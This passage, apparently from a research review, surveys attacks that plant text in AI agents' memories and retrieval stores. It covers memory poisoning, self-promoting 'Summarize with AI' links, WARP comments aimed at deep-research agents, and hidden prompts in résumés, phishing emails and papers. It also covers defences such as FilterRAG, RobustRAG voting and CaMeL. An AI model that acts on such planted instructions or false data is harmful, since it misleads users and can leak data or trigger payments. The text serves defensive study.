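Just six genuine records almost stopped the attack on both models when the agent retrieved three at a time. With GPT-4o-mini, the genuine records usually kept the planted ones out of the results, and injection success fell from 100% to 27%. Llama still accepted nearly all the false claims during the attack but didn't apply them to the later question.

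The attack became effective again when the agent retrieved more records. In the last two rows the attacker asked four questions, so the memory held only about ten records, and retrieving ten would have returned nearly all of them. A real hospital's memory would be far larger, and Sunil and colleagues expect an attacker to have great difficulty against millions of records.

Their test also made the attack harder in ways unrelated to the genuine records. They allowed two to four attack questions, while Dong and colleagues used 15 for each pair of patients, each in several shortened versions. They also ranked records by how many characters differed from the new question, whereas Dong and colleagues mainly used embeddings. They tested one pair of patients and one question, which is a narrow basis for a general conclusion.

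Dong and colleagues' own results suggest that a full memory protects against the attack better in some tasks than in others. When they increased the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100, success at swapping patients fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, but success at swapping products stayed above 96%. They suggest that questions about different patients are short and similar, so other patients' records can be retrieved instead of the planted ones. Shopping requests vary more, so few other records may resemble a planted record about one product, however large the memory grows.

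Later work supports the concern about text from outside. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents and found that false memories moved 55% to 67% of answers towards the attacker's goal when the agents had no defence. Memories from tools or other agents did more damage than those that users typed. But some published attacks of this kind are less practical than they sound. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that one that used hostile web pages needed the agent to store the same text hundreds of times. Software that removes duplicates would stop it.

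### Companies that put themselves in the notes

Ordinary businesses have used memory poisoning as marketing. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were adding instructions to "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in, to summarise the page and to remember the company, for example as a trusted source. Some companies also included whole paragraphs of advertising.

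Microsoft's researchers searched links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this type from 31 companies. The companies worked in fields including health, finance and legal services, and one sold security products. Free software made the buttons easy to add, and its makers promoted it as a way to get cited in AI answers.

This attack resembles the Northfield brochure, but a saved note could influence every later comparison of office chairs instead of just one. A rule that lets only the user create memories might stop the brochure, but it would allow the buttons, because the instruction comes from a link that the visitor clicked and the assistant receives it as the visitor's own request.

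Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many succeeded. It says results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in Copilot. The number of companies may be higher than 31, because a search of email would miss buttons that appear only on web pages.

### CoSnitch and the password change

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes three flaws in the consumer version of Copilot, one of which concerned memory. If a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page that contained hidden instructions, it returned an ordinary summary and saved the attacker's text as a memory. In one demonstration, the saved text was a claim that a known software vulnerability posed no risk.

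The false memory remained after the user changed their password, ended all open sessions and registered the device again. These steps shut out an intruder who has stolen a password or is still logged in, but this attacker was not logged in and no longer needed the account. The false note was part of the user's own data, and it stayed until the user found and deleted it.

Varonis reported the flaws in December 2025. In the same month, Microsoft told Rehberger that it had fixed a similar attack that used an uploaded file against the same product. Microsoft did not release its patches for CoSnitch until 18 August 2026, and Varonis said it had seen no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

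### Whether criminals use it

IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* reported that attackers were not yet using the technique widely in 2026. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the technology company Conscia, said that most demonstrations came from security researchers and that organisations still had time to prepare.

Microsoft's search gives his view some support. The company searched for links containing words such as "remember" and "trusted". The search could also have found such links emailed by a criminal, but all the cases it found came from real companies.

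But the search could not have found notes planted through documents or web pages, and operators had few other ways to look for them. According to Rehberger, Microsoft still stated in its documentation in April 2026 that Copilot's audit logs did not record changes to its memory. A business that suspected an attack from the previous year might have had only the memories themselves to check. Kasabji is probably right that criminal use is rare, but there is much better evidence of this for emailed links than for the other routes.

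### What a user can check

Most assistants let users see and delete their saved memories. Microsoft 365 Copilot lists them in its personalisation settings, where a user can remove individual entries or turn the feature off. ChatGPT offers the same controls and temporary chats that do not use memory. In Rehberger's tests, both products displayed a "Memory updated" notice when they saved something. Users have the best chance of catching a false entry when this notice appears, because the page or file that caused the entry is still open.

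Microsoft advises people to delete any memory they don't remember creating. This is hard because assistants now save many notes without being asked, and users won't recognise all the genuine ones. They will notice a strange entry but may overlook the name of a travel provider. Clearing the whole memory after clicking a suspicious link is more reliable, but it also deletes the useful notes.

Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a doubtful recommendation and give references. The answer may reveal that the assistant is relying on a saved note, but it may just be a plausible justification, because the model still has the false note in its context when it writes the answer. Looking up the travel provider on the employer's own website would be a better test.

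Deleting a note stops the assistant from using it again, but does not correct a report the assistant has already helped write. Users are also unlikely to notice when an attacker has removed a genuine memory.

### When many users share one memory

When users share an agent's memory, as in the MINJA experiments, anyone who can ask the agent a question can affect what it tells everyone else. The owner of a personal memory might spot a mistake, but a nurse using an agent with shared memory sees only its answer and may have no access to the records the answer is based on.

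The damage can also spread after the attacker has stopped. The hospital agent in Dong and colleagues' tests saved every exchange, because its users could not easily tell whether an answer was right. If a nurse's question about patient A triggers the false reasoning, the agent stores that exchange as well. An operator would therefore have to find and delete the records that honest users created by accident as well as the attacker's.

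Automatic screening has given uneven results. Sunil and colleagues had a model score each new record for trustworthiness before saving it. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 records, leaving the agent with no new memories. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it saved 82 records and gave each a perfect score, although 54 contained the attacker's instructions. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag suspicious questions. A prompt tailored to the patient swap caught 131 of 135 attack questions, but the same prompt caught none of the 135 aimed at the shopping agent.

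An operator could reduce the risk by saving and retrieving less, but would lose some of the benefit of memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that readily saving and recalling memories improves an agent's performance on long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities.

Giving each user a separate memory would stop one person's questions from changing another's answers, unless the attacker took over the victim's account. Microsoft recommends enforcing this separation with software outside the model, since a model may not follow an instruction to keep users apart. But the designers shared the memory among hospital staff so that a query the agent had worked out for one doctor could help it answer another, and separate memories would remove that advantage.

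## From 2025: who can plant text and who does

The memory attacks started with something an outsider can do, such as publishing a page or asking a question. In most of the poisoning experiments, the researchers put the hostile documents into the store themselves and measured what happened next, so the results don't show how often an outsider could have done the same.

### The objection about write access

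Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, write that attacks on retrieval generally assume write access to the store, and that this assumption is often unrealistic for proprietary or curated stores. PoisonedRAG and *Phantom* both make it.

Later work has mostly narrowed the assumption that an attacker can add documents, without removing it. *MIRAGE* (2025) allows the attacker a single document and calls this more realistic than allowing several. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) considers it realistic that an attacker can insert documents but can't read or delete any. *ToxicRAG* (2026) says explicitly that whether a particular deployment grants such access is outside its scope. An attack that needs one document instead of five takes less effort and is harder to spot, but the attacker must still be able to add that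 document.

The assumption that an attacker can plant text is usually defended by saying that many stores are open to outsiders. *InceptionRAG* (2026) argues that systems covering general subjects often take in unverified sources. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) gives wikis, crawled web pages and user-submitted documents as examples, and points out that anyone who can edit a shared wiki page needs no insider access. It also notes that vendors build vector databases for many simultaneous writers, but this point is weaker because those writers could all be insiders.

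Company inboxes and support desks exist to receive messages from outsiders, and shared drives fill up with files from customers and suppliers. In an example from *Rag 'n Roll* (De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino, 2024), a stranger emails Alice, pretending to be her contact Bob with a new address. When Alice later asks her assistant for Bob's address, it gives her the one the stranger sent.

The objection therefore holds for a repair manual that three engineers maintain, and fails for a mailbox.

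### Getting in and getting found

Getting a document into a store is only part of the difficulty, because the retriever also has to select it. Deployments differ on both counts:

| Deployment | How an outsider gets text in | What could keep it from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé screening, or an assistant that summarises every new email | Apply for a job or send a message | Very little, since the software reads each item |
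| Chatbot that answers from past support tickets | Submit a ticket | Other tickets about the same fault |
| Search across a mailbox | Send a message | Thousands of other messages |
| Agent that searches the open web | Post a comment or edit a page | Moderators and the search engine's ranking |
| Shared company drive | Persuade an employee or partner to save a file | Other files on the subject, and access permissions |
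| Curated manuals or policies | Deceive an editor, recruit an insider or break in | Possibly very little, if the store covers each subject once |

In several of these, one of the two difficulties is large and the other is small. A mailbox is easy to write to, but a planted message has to outrank years of others. A false policy would be hard to get into a curated store, but once there it might have to outrank only one genuine document. The first row is the most exposed because an attacker faces neither difficulty.

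### Four steps to a successful attack

A planted document achieves its purpose only if it enters the store, the retriever selects it, the model uses it, and a person or program acts on the result:

chance of success = (chance of insertion) × (chance of retrieval once inserted) × (chance of use once retrieved) × (chance of action once used)

Suppose the brochure from Northfield, the office-chair supplier, is already in the buyer's document store. The following rates are invented. The retriever selects the brochure for 50% of questions about chairs, the brochure leads the model to rank Northfield first in 60% of those answers, and the buyer places an order in 40% of those cases.

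0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12

So out of 1,000 questions, 500 retrieve the brochure, 300 of those get a distorted ranking, and 120 of those end in an order, a success rate of 12%. If the purchasing department files one in four unsolicited brochures, Northfield's chance of success per question, before it sends the brochure, is 3%.

An experiment that gives the brochure directly to the model would yield a figure of 60%, which is correct for that step but a poor forecast of orders. The last step also depends on what the assistant can do. If it places orders itself whenever it ranks a supplier first, the 40% becomes 100% and the overall rate rises from 12% to 30%.

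Filling in the formula with the best published figure for each step would be a mistake, because a text that does well at one step may do badly at the next. In the PoisonedRAG tests, a passage that only repeated the question ranked high but rarely changed the answer.

### Rag 'n Roll: retrieval and use together

De Stefano and colleagues ran an early test of the two middle steps, retrieval and the false answer, in one system. Most existing attacks aimed to raise a document's rank in the search, and they wanted to know how often a higher rank led to a false answer. They assumed the attacker could insert the document, and did not test whether anyone would act on the answers.

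They built a chatbot with the recommended settings of LangChain, a popular toolkit for retrieval systems. It used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and retrieved six passages for each question. The store held a genuine Wikipedia page for each of 119 factual questions, plus 3,000 unrelated pages. For each question they planted one false document, either as written or with extra text meant to raise its rank. These are the results when that text came just before the false claim:

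| Planted document | False answer only | Both answers | Genuine answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 74.8% |
| False document with nothing added | 19.3% | 18.5% | 42.9% |
| With an optimised string of words (ASC) | 18.5% | 15.1% | 49.6% |
| With a more fluent optimised string (PAT) | 24.4% | 17.6% | 42.0% |
| With linking sentences from a language model (IDEM) | 37.0% | 16.0% | 35.3% |
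| With the question itself (Query+) | 38.7% | 19.3% | 38.7% |

The remaining replies contained neither answer. According to the paper's summary, most attacks settle around 40%, or up to 60% if replies containing both answers count as successes. In the main comparison, only the last two rows come close to those rates. The ASC string, which takes the most technical effort, did no better than adding nothing.

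Retrieval was probably not the main obstacle. On average, about two of the six passages came from the false document even when it had no added text. But the genuine page also supplied passages, and the model often answered from them instead. In PoisonedRAG's main test, by contrast, planted passages displaced nearly all the genuine ones.

Splitting the documents into passages also weakened some attacks, an effect that tests that insert ready-made passages don't measure. When the added text was at the start of a document, splitting could separate it from the false claim further down. Across the four methods, the false answer appeared alone in 18.3% of replies when the added text was at the start, and in 27.4% when it was next to the claim.

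An attacker can recover some of the lost success rate by planting more documents. In a smaller test with 20 questions, six planted versions of a false document succeeded about 60% of the time against one genuine page and about 45% of the time against four.

Changing the chatbot's settings helped less. When the researchers combined the settings that had looked most resistant, including GPT-4 and 12 retrieved passages, the attacks still made the chatbot give only the false answer in 17% to 43% of cases. The most effective attack used a small language model to rewrite the document to rank well in searches.

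These models are old, and the software scored replies by matching strings. The gap between ranking and answering is more likely to hold for newer systems, because any system that retrieves genuine text alongside planted text will have some version of it.

### WARP: adding a comment to a page that agents already read

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov avoided the write-access problem by choosing pages that anyone can edit. They studied deep-research agents, which run many web searches for one question and write a report with citations. An attacker can't predict those searches, but the agents often retrieved the same Reddit threads, videos and forum posts however the user worded the question.

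Their attack, Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning (WARP), exploits this. The attacker searches a topic repeatedly to find an editable page that keeps coming up, adds a short recommendation to it, and waits for an agent to retrieve the page.

In tests, three open systems, Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink, used GPT-4o-mini to answer 176 questions on 11 topics, including dating apps, antivirus software and how to cancel a Comcast subscription. Pages written by users made up 17% to 23% of what the systems retrieved.

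To avoid misleading real people, the researchers altered the search results before they reached the agent instead of editing the live pages. In the main test, they chose the user-written page that each agent retrieved most often for a topic. They then added about 13 words to that page's search excerpt to promote something made up, such as a restaurant.

| Agent | Runs that retrieved the altered page | Reports that cited it | Reports that named the invented product | Naming rate when the agent retrieved the page |
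|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

According to the paper's abstract, agents retrieved the planted text in 57% to 76% of runs and cited it in 38% to 51% of reports. In the last column of the detailed results table, however, 38% to 51% is the share of reports that named the invented product when the agent had retrieved the page. Over all runs, 34% to 61% of reports cited the page and 22% to 37% named the product.

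Multiplying the rates for the two steps, as in the Northfield example, gives the share of all reports that named the product. For STORM, that share is 0.762 × 0.486 = 0.37.

Success also varied by topic. Agents often retrieved the altered page for questions about cancelling Comcast, but never for questions about weight-loss supplements. When they retrieved it, they named an invented alternative to the AAA roadside service in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models are warier of an unknown cryptocurrency.

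In the main test, the researchers helped the attacker by making sure that the search excerpts, which are only about 25 words long, contained the planted text. A real search engine chooses the excerpt itself and may leave out a new comment. In a second test, they gave the agents full Reddit threads, with about 130 planted words at the end of up to three pages per topic. The planted words made up at most 4% of the retrieved text, but 18% to 31% of all reports still named the product.

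Nobody tested whether a real comment would stay up long enough for a search engine to index it. Indexing might take weeks, and moderators might delete the comment first. The researchers also could not try the full attack on OpenAI's or Google's deep-research products, because those run their searches on the companies' own servers and testing them would have meant publishing false claims on the live web.

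The comparison was limited to citations. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research, but only 0.4% (three of 748) of those from OpenAI's product. The two products may therefore differ considerably in their exposure to planted text, although an agent can also use pages it doesn't cite.

WARP answers the write-access objection for agents that search the open web. It provides no evidence about a company's private store.

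### A supplement that does not exist

After an early version of the paper became public, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements said that people were already trying to manipulate AI answers through their forums. They changed their moderation practices in response.

The researchers then adapted 460 questions from such communities, mostly about substances with little good evidence behind them, and used them to test Co-STORM with one page altered. The agent received the planted text in 99 runs (21.5%), and 46 reports (10%) mentioned the fake supplement.

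The paper describes this as recommending a fake compound 10% of the time, but the software only checked whether the compound's name appeared. The rate is lower than in the main test, mainly because the questions were more varied and retrieved the altered page less often. Once the agent had the altered text, it named the compound about as often as in the main test. No patient read these reports, so the experiment does not show how many people would have looked for the compound or taken it.

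### Hidden text in résumés

The best count of what people plant in practice comes from hiring. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 résumés, dated from 2019 to 2025, from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. They used a program to search for text that a human reader would not see, such as white words on a white page, and then used a language model to assess whether each passage was an attempt to manipulate the screening. They flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%.

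Over 90% of the 1% of résumés that were flagged contained no instruction to an AI, only hidden professional content such as lists of skills. Going by the shares in the two datasets, roughly 140 résumés contained a command, or fewer than one in a thousand overall.

In 2019, before language models commonly screened résumés, applicants were already hiding keywords in them to get past software that matched words. In the dataset that goes back to 2019, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The paper's abstract reports a noticeable increase over the past one to two years, which fits the 2024 peak better than the later decline. In the other dataset, the estimated number of résumés with hidden keywords kept growing because more people applied.

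The 1% could be too high or too low. The researchers checked a sample of the flags by hand and estimated that 86% were right, which would leave about 1,750 of the 2,030. They also checked 100 résumés that two detectors had passed and found nothing hidden. But 100 is too few to rule out that the detectors miss something in one of every hundred résumés they pass, which would roughly double the total.

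All the hidden commands the researchers found were in ordinary readable language, with none of the optimised, unnatural strings that many laboratory attacks use. This may be because applicants can't test a company's screening system, or because a plain sentence is easy to try.

The résumé data did not include hiring decisions, and the researchers deliberately did not test the hidden text on working systems, so nobody knows whether it got anyone an interview. *ResumeShield* (2026) describes controlled experiments by others in which planted self-promotion improved a candidate's ranking when rivals were similar and few of them did the same, but the advantage collapsed once the practice became widespread.

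### Hidden instructions in phishing emails

In a *Threat Spotlight* blog post in July 2025, the security company Barracuda reported that attackers were hiding malicious prompts in harmless-looking emails. On 7 October 2026, it described a campaign that combined such a prompt with ordinary phishing, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

The message looked like internal correspondence and carried a password-protected attachment, with the password in the text. Opening the attachment would lead to stolen login details or malware. The hidden part was addressed to the recipient's AI assistant and could make the assistant's summary present the email as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false task to change a supplier's payment details.

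Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and the report includes no case of an assistant obeying the emails. The emails are good evidence that criminals now write for assistants as well as people, but they don't show that the tactic works.

Some phishers hide text in emails, apparently to make AI spam filters rate them as harmless. The security company Sublime Security found emails padded with invisible filler, in one case an entire romance novel. Luke Wescott, an engineer there, had seen a few dozen cases in a single week. "We did not see it work," he told IT Brew in *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks*. The filler targets the spam filter, not a retrieval chatbot, but an email that gets past the filter may end up in a mailbox that an assistant searches.

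### Hidden instructions on web pages

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for planted instructions in an archive that gathers 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. The search did not cover social media. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026). Without a count, the percentage gives little indication of how common these cases are.

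Planted instructions are hard to count because many of Google's early detections were research papers and articles about prompt injection. The real instructions included pranks, requests for AI systems to stay away, and attempts by businesses to promote themselves, as the 31 companies with "Summarize with AI" buttons did. A small number were meant to make an assistant send out private data or delete files. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google as saying that it saw no significant use of the more advanced methods researchers had published in 2025, and that it concluded attackers had not yet adopted them at scale.

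*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) confirmed planted instructions on thousands of pages, most of them generated from a small set of templates. This reuse suggests that planting instructions is becoming routine, but also makes the common versions easier to recognise.

The security company Forcepoint found ten prompt injection payloads in the wild. One gave an assistant complete instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Forcepoint considered it ready for use rather than a test. The article does not report that any assistant made the payment.

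### Attempts and proven harm

These surveys mostly cover the first of the four steps. A web archive contains the page but not the answers of agents that read it, and an email filter has no access to the summary an assistant later writes. The operator could see more, but has little reason to publish it. The lack of confirmed victims is therefore only weak evidence that the attempts fail.

Researchers at the University of Turin hid instructions in 100 real academic papers and asked ChatGPT and Gemini to review them. Instructions to review a paper favourably worked more than 98% of the time on both, according to Search Engine Journal. The researchers gave each model the paper directly, so they did not test whether planted text would get into a chatbot's sources or be retrieved from them. A human reviewer who uploads a manuscript to a chatbot also gives it the text directly. Another researcher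 has identified 18 real manuscripts with hidden prompts for AI reviewers, but that count does not show how many got a better review.

The outcome is clearer in a Connecticut lawsuit, where a man representing himself filed a motion in July 2026 with instructions to AI systems scattered through it in tiny white type. Court staff noticed the unusual amount of blank space. The judge, who had been reading the file on paper, ruled the attempt improper even though it had failed, and sanctioned the man.

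## 2024 to 2026: defences and what they guarantee

In the Connecticut case, court staff noticed odd blank space on a page. A chatbot may answer thousands of questions without anyone looking at its sources, so the operator needs automated checks. These can run at every stage from a document's arrival in the store to the moment an assistant acts on it. Most only make an attack less likely to work, but a few guarantee that it fails if certain conditions hold.

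### Checking documents before they enter the store

An admission check controls which documents may enter the store. It can be as simple as letting only three engineers add to a repair manual, or having a second person approve each new policy. These checks work better with provenance, a record of where a document came from and who has changed it.

Two of the systems that Xu and colleagues reviewed keep provenance records. D-RAG decentralises provenance and access control, and Proof-Carrying Answers uses cryptography to tie an answer to the evidence behind it. Two others, Who Taught the Lie? and RAG-Forensics, trace a bad answer back to the passages that caused it so that the operator can delete them.

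Provenance records can show who supplied a text, but not whether it is true. The false sales report in the ConfusedPilot experiment came from a real employee, and Northfield's brochure does come from Northfield. The records are still useful because an operator who finds one false document can look for others from the same source. But they have to track the text as well as the file. When Copilot copied hidden instructions from a downloaded report into a new Word document, the new document's author was an honest employee.

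The bluntest way to filter what an agent retrieves from the open web is to exclude every page that ordinary users can write. Zhang and colleagues, who devised the WARP attack, tested this by blocking eight sites with such pages in Co-STORM and rerunning all 176 questions. The agent did not search for replacements, so it retrieved an average of 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and cited 12.9 sources instead of 14.9. A language model scored the reports 4.26 out of 5, down from 4.30.

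The paper's abstract says that blocking degrades the reports, which is more than those scores support. The researchers argue that the scores mostly reflect how well the model writes and would barely change if first-hand accounts were lost. That seems right for questions such as whether a vacuum cleaner lasts, where Reddit may have the best evidence, though someone asking about visa rules would lose little without it. A fixed list of sites also misses other pages that the public can edit and ordinary sites that an attacker has broken into.

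### Checking permissions before the model reads a passage

A permission check compares the user's access rights with the access list of each passage and drops any passage the user may not open. The software has to do this before it builds the context, because a model that receives a passage may reveal it even when instructed to keep it secret. A model cannot reveal a passage it never received, however the question is worded.

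Some stores link their records in a graph, so a search can move from a customer to an order to an invoice. These links may lead from a permitted record to a forbidden one. Retrieval Pivot, one of the systems in the survey by Xu and colleagues, checks permission again at every link.

This is one of the firmest guarantees available, but it covers only one kind of leak. It fails if the permissions are out of date or wrong, as with the salary spreadsheet in a folder open to all staff. It did not stop EchoLeak, which took data that the victim was entitled to read. It also does not help against extraction attacks on a public chatbot, where every visitor may retrieve every document.

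Sometimes the operator wants a reader to see only part of a document. Bodea and colleagues point out that where the operator should remove private details then depends on which details the search uses. If a clinic's chatbot finds records by patient name, removing the names from the store would break the search, so the operator has to remove them from the passages after retrieval.

### Filters for suspicious text

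Permission checks keep unauthorised readers from seeing private documents. An operator can also filter what the retriever returns to protect readers from planted documents. The simplest filter discards text with unusually high perplexity, which should catch the garbled documents from the jamming experiments.

Filtering out oddly worded text fails when the planted text reads well. Zhang and colleagues compared 300 genuine search excerpts from user-written pages with 300 that contained their planted recommendations. They tried three detectors based on how predictable the text was, which scored between 0.62 and 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The usual filter, which removes the least predictable excerpts, would do worse than these scores suggest. It would have discarded more genuine excerpts than planted ones, because the planted text was more fluent.

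A different approach looks for text that tries too hard to answer the question. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, designed a filter called FilterRAG for PoisonedRAG's passages, which have to match a question and assert an answer in very little space. A small language model first answers the question from one retrieved passage. The software then calculates how densely the passage repeats words related to the question and that answer:

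density = (occurrences of words related to the question or answer) / (number of different words in the passage)

Suppose a planted memo has 20 different words, and related words occur 12 times, so its density is 0.6. A page from the staff handbook might have 80 different words, with related words occurring 16 times, for a density of 0.2. With a threshold of 0.4, the filter discards the memo and keeps the page.

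The threshold is hard to choose because setting it too high lets planted text through and setting it too low removes legitimate text. A short FAQ entry, which repeats the question and answers it in a line, would probably look just like an attack. Edemacu and colleagues also built a version that learns from several measurements instead of using one threshold, but it needs labelled examples of planted text. They report accuracy close to that of the original systems. However, they assumed the attack they had designed the filter to catch. An attacker who knew the formula could pad the passage with unrelated words, though this might lower its search ranking.

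Other filters compare the retrieved passages with one another. According to the survey by Xu and colleagues, TrustRAG clusters the passages and GRADA links them in a graph, and both look for passages with weak support from the rest. This works when the planted passage differs from the others. It could remove genuine passages instead if an attacker has planted several that agree, or if the one document with the new holiday policy contradicts five old ones.

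A language model could also read each passage and judge whether somebody is trying to manipulate the answer. Zhang and colleagues calculated that, for their three research agents, screening only user-written pages would add 7% to 11% to the number of model calls, and screening every page would add 33% to 61%. They did not measure how many planted texts the screening would catch. They expect a cheaper, specially trained detector to lag behind attackers and to discard honest posts that recommend a product.

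Checking the finished report worked no better. Each manipulated report was compared with the one the agent wrote for the same question without an attack. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, these pairs scored between 0.86 and 0.89 on average, while pairs of clean reports on different questions about the same topic scored only 0.72 to 0.80. The attack had changed only a sentence or two. An operator would not normally have the clean version, so detecting the attack in practice would be even harder.

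### Letting the passages vote

If a filter cannot reliably find the hostile passage, the operator can limit how much any one passage affects the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for this called RobustRAG. The model answers from each passage separately, instead of reading them all at once, and the software then combines the answers. A hostile passage can corrupt the answer drawn from it but not the answers drawn from other passages.

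Suppose the retriever returns nine passages about carrying over holiday. The model answers nine times, and seven answers say five days while two say ten. An attacker who wants the chatbot to say ten does best by replacing passages that supported five:

| Passages replaced | Votes for five days | Votes for ten days | Chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 2 | Five |
| One | 6 | 3 | Five |
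| Two | 5 | 4 | Five |
| Three | 4 | 5 | Ten |

Each replacement takes one vote from the leading answer and gives it to the rival, so the lead shrinks by two. The answer is safe as long as

lead > 2 × (passages replaced)

Here the lead is five, so the answer stays the same after two replacements but can change after three. The wording of the planted passages makes no difference, because each gets only one vote. The guarantee therefore covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, which testing against known attacks cannot do.

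A plain vote works for multiple-choice questions, but with open questions it would count "Mount Everest" from one passage and "Everest is the highest" from another as different answers. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and keeps those that occur often enough. The model then writes the final answer from these keywords without seeing the passages again. A second version combines the model's predictions for each next token, and one passage can shift the total for any token by only a limited amount.

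To measure the guarantee, Xiang and colleagues used 100 questions from each collection, retrieved ten passages for each from Google Search, and assumed that an attacker controlled one of them. They then worked out whether any possible text in that passage could make the answer wrong. The share of questions for which none could is the certified accuracy. These are the results for Llama-2-7B, using the keyword version for open questions:

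| Questions | Ordinary retrieval, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| RealtimeQA, open | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Natural Questions, open | 57% | 56% | 31% |

Across two models and both versions, certified accuracy was 69% to 71% on the multiple-choice questions and 31% to 38% on the open questions from RealtimeQA. Ordinary retrieval has no certified accuracy, because a single passage can change the answer.

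The certified figures are lower bounds, and the system did much better against known attacks. On the open RealtimeQA questions, planted instructions controlled the ordinary Llama system's answer 97% of the time. With the keyword version of RobustRAG, they succeeded 12% of the time and accuracy was 64%. Part of the gap between that 64% and the certified 34% comes from the method of proof, which counts a question as unprotected when there are too many possible keyword combinations to check.

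The defence made answers 1.16 to 3.65 times slower. Ten separate calls take less than ten times as long because each includes only one passage. Operators can also put passages in small groups, which gives the model more information in each call but leaves fewer votes. With Mistral-7B, groups of three recovered a seven-point loss of accuracy on ordinary questions but weakened the guarantee.

The larger problem is that the guarantee holds only if genuine, useful passages outnumber malicious ones. When the attacker controlled five of ten passages, certified accuracy fell to zero. PoisonedRAG's main test, with five passages planted and five retrieved, would leave no genuine passages in the vote. An attacker may easily break the condition in a company store, because a well-kept store gives the holiday rule in only one place, and a single planted passage is then enough for a tie. The method suits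 web searches, where many independent pages repeat the same fact. It does not yet handle questions that require combining two documents, since no single passage could produce the answer.

### Training the model to rank its instructions

The defences described so far leave the model unchanged, but developers also train models to rank instructions by source, so that the operator's instructions outrank the user's and commands in web pages or emails have no authority. OpenAI does this partly by training models against an automated attacker, GPT-Red. The models learn to resist its attacks while still completing the user's task.

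OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect prompt injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79% in the company's automated tests. The failure rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. The model also resisted 99.99% of users' direct attempts to override the operator's instructions.

An outside company, Gray Swan, tested the model with 1,810 attacks chosen from its public competitions, allowing 15 attempts at each scenario. The estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also reports that, among its agent safety tests, Claude Opus 5 improved most on prompt injection. According to The Decoder, attackers succeeded in a Gray Swan test 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, and in none of 129 browser scenarios. The two developers may not have used the same set of attacks,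 so the figures are better for comparing each developer's models over time than for ranking the developers.

The number of attempts matters because an attacker can easily send more emails. VentureBeat gives figures from February 2026 for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 16 attempts would be enough for a 95% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts therefore help an attacker a lot, but less than independence would imply, probably because some scenarios resist nearly every attempt.

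Training is also limited because it teaches the model to ignore commands, and a false statement is not a command. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) compared planted instructions with planted data on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Planted instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time under any defence, and only 0.2% with no added defence, so most of the resistance came from the model's own training. Planted data succeeded much more often, reaching 23.1% even against one version of CaMeL, a system designed to control how data moves.

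### CaMeL: restricting where untrusted data can go

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in 2025 to protect assistants that use tools. It uses ordinary software to track where each piece of data came from and decide what the assistant may do with it, so the model does not have to recognise an attack.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how the parts work together. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to send a budget to Bob, using the address in his latest email, and a stranger has sent her an email that pretends to be from Bob:

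1. A privileged model receives only Alice's request. It writes a short program that finds Bob's email, extracts the address, and sends the budget there.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. The stranger can influence this address but cannot add a step to the program, because the privileged model never reads the email.
3. The software labels each value with its source and with the people allowed to read it. The address comes from an untrusted email, and only employees may read the budget.
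4. Before sending anything, the software checks the operator's policy. It refuses, because the budget would go to an address outside the list of permitted readers.

The third and fourth steps are essential. Using two separate models stops the stranger from changing the plan, but the unchanged plan would still send the budget to a false address if it contained one. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL on newer models with the policy checks switched off, and in one category 138 of 141 attacks on the model MiMo-v2.5 succeeded. CaMeL blocked every attack when the checks were on.

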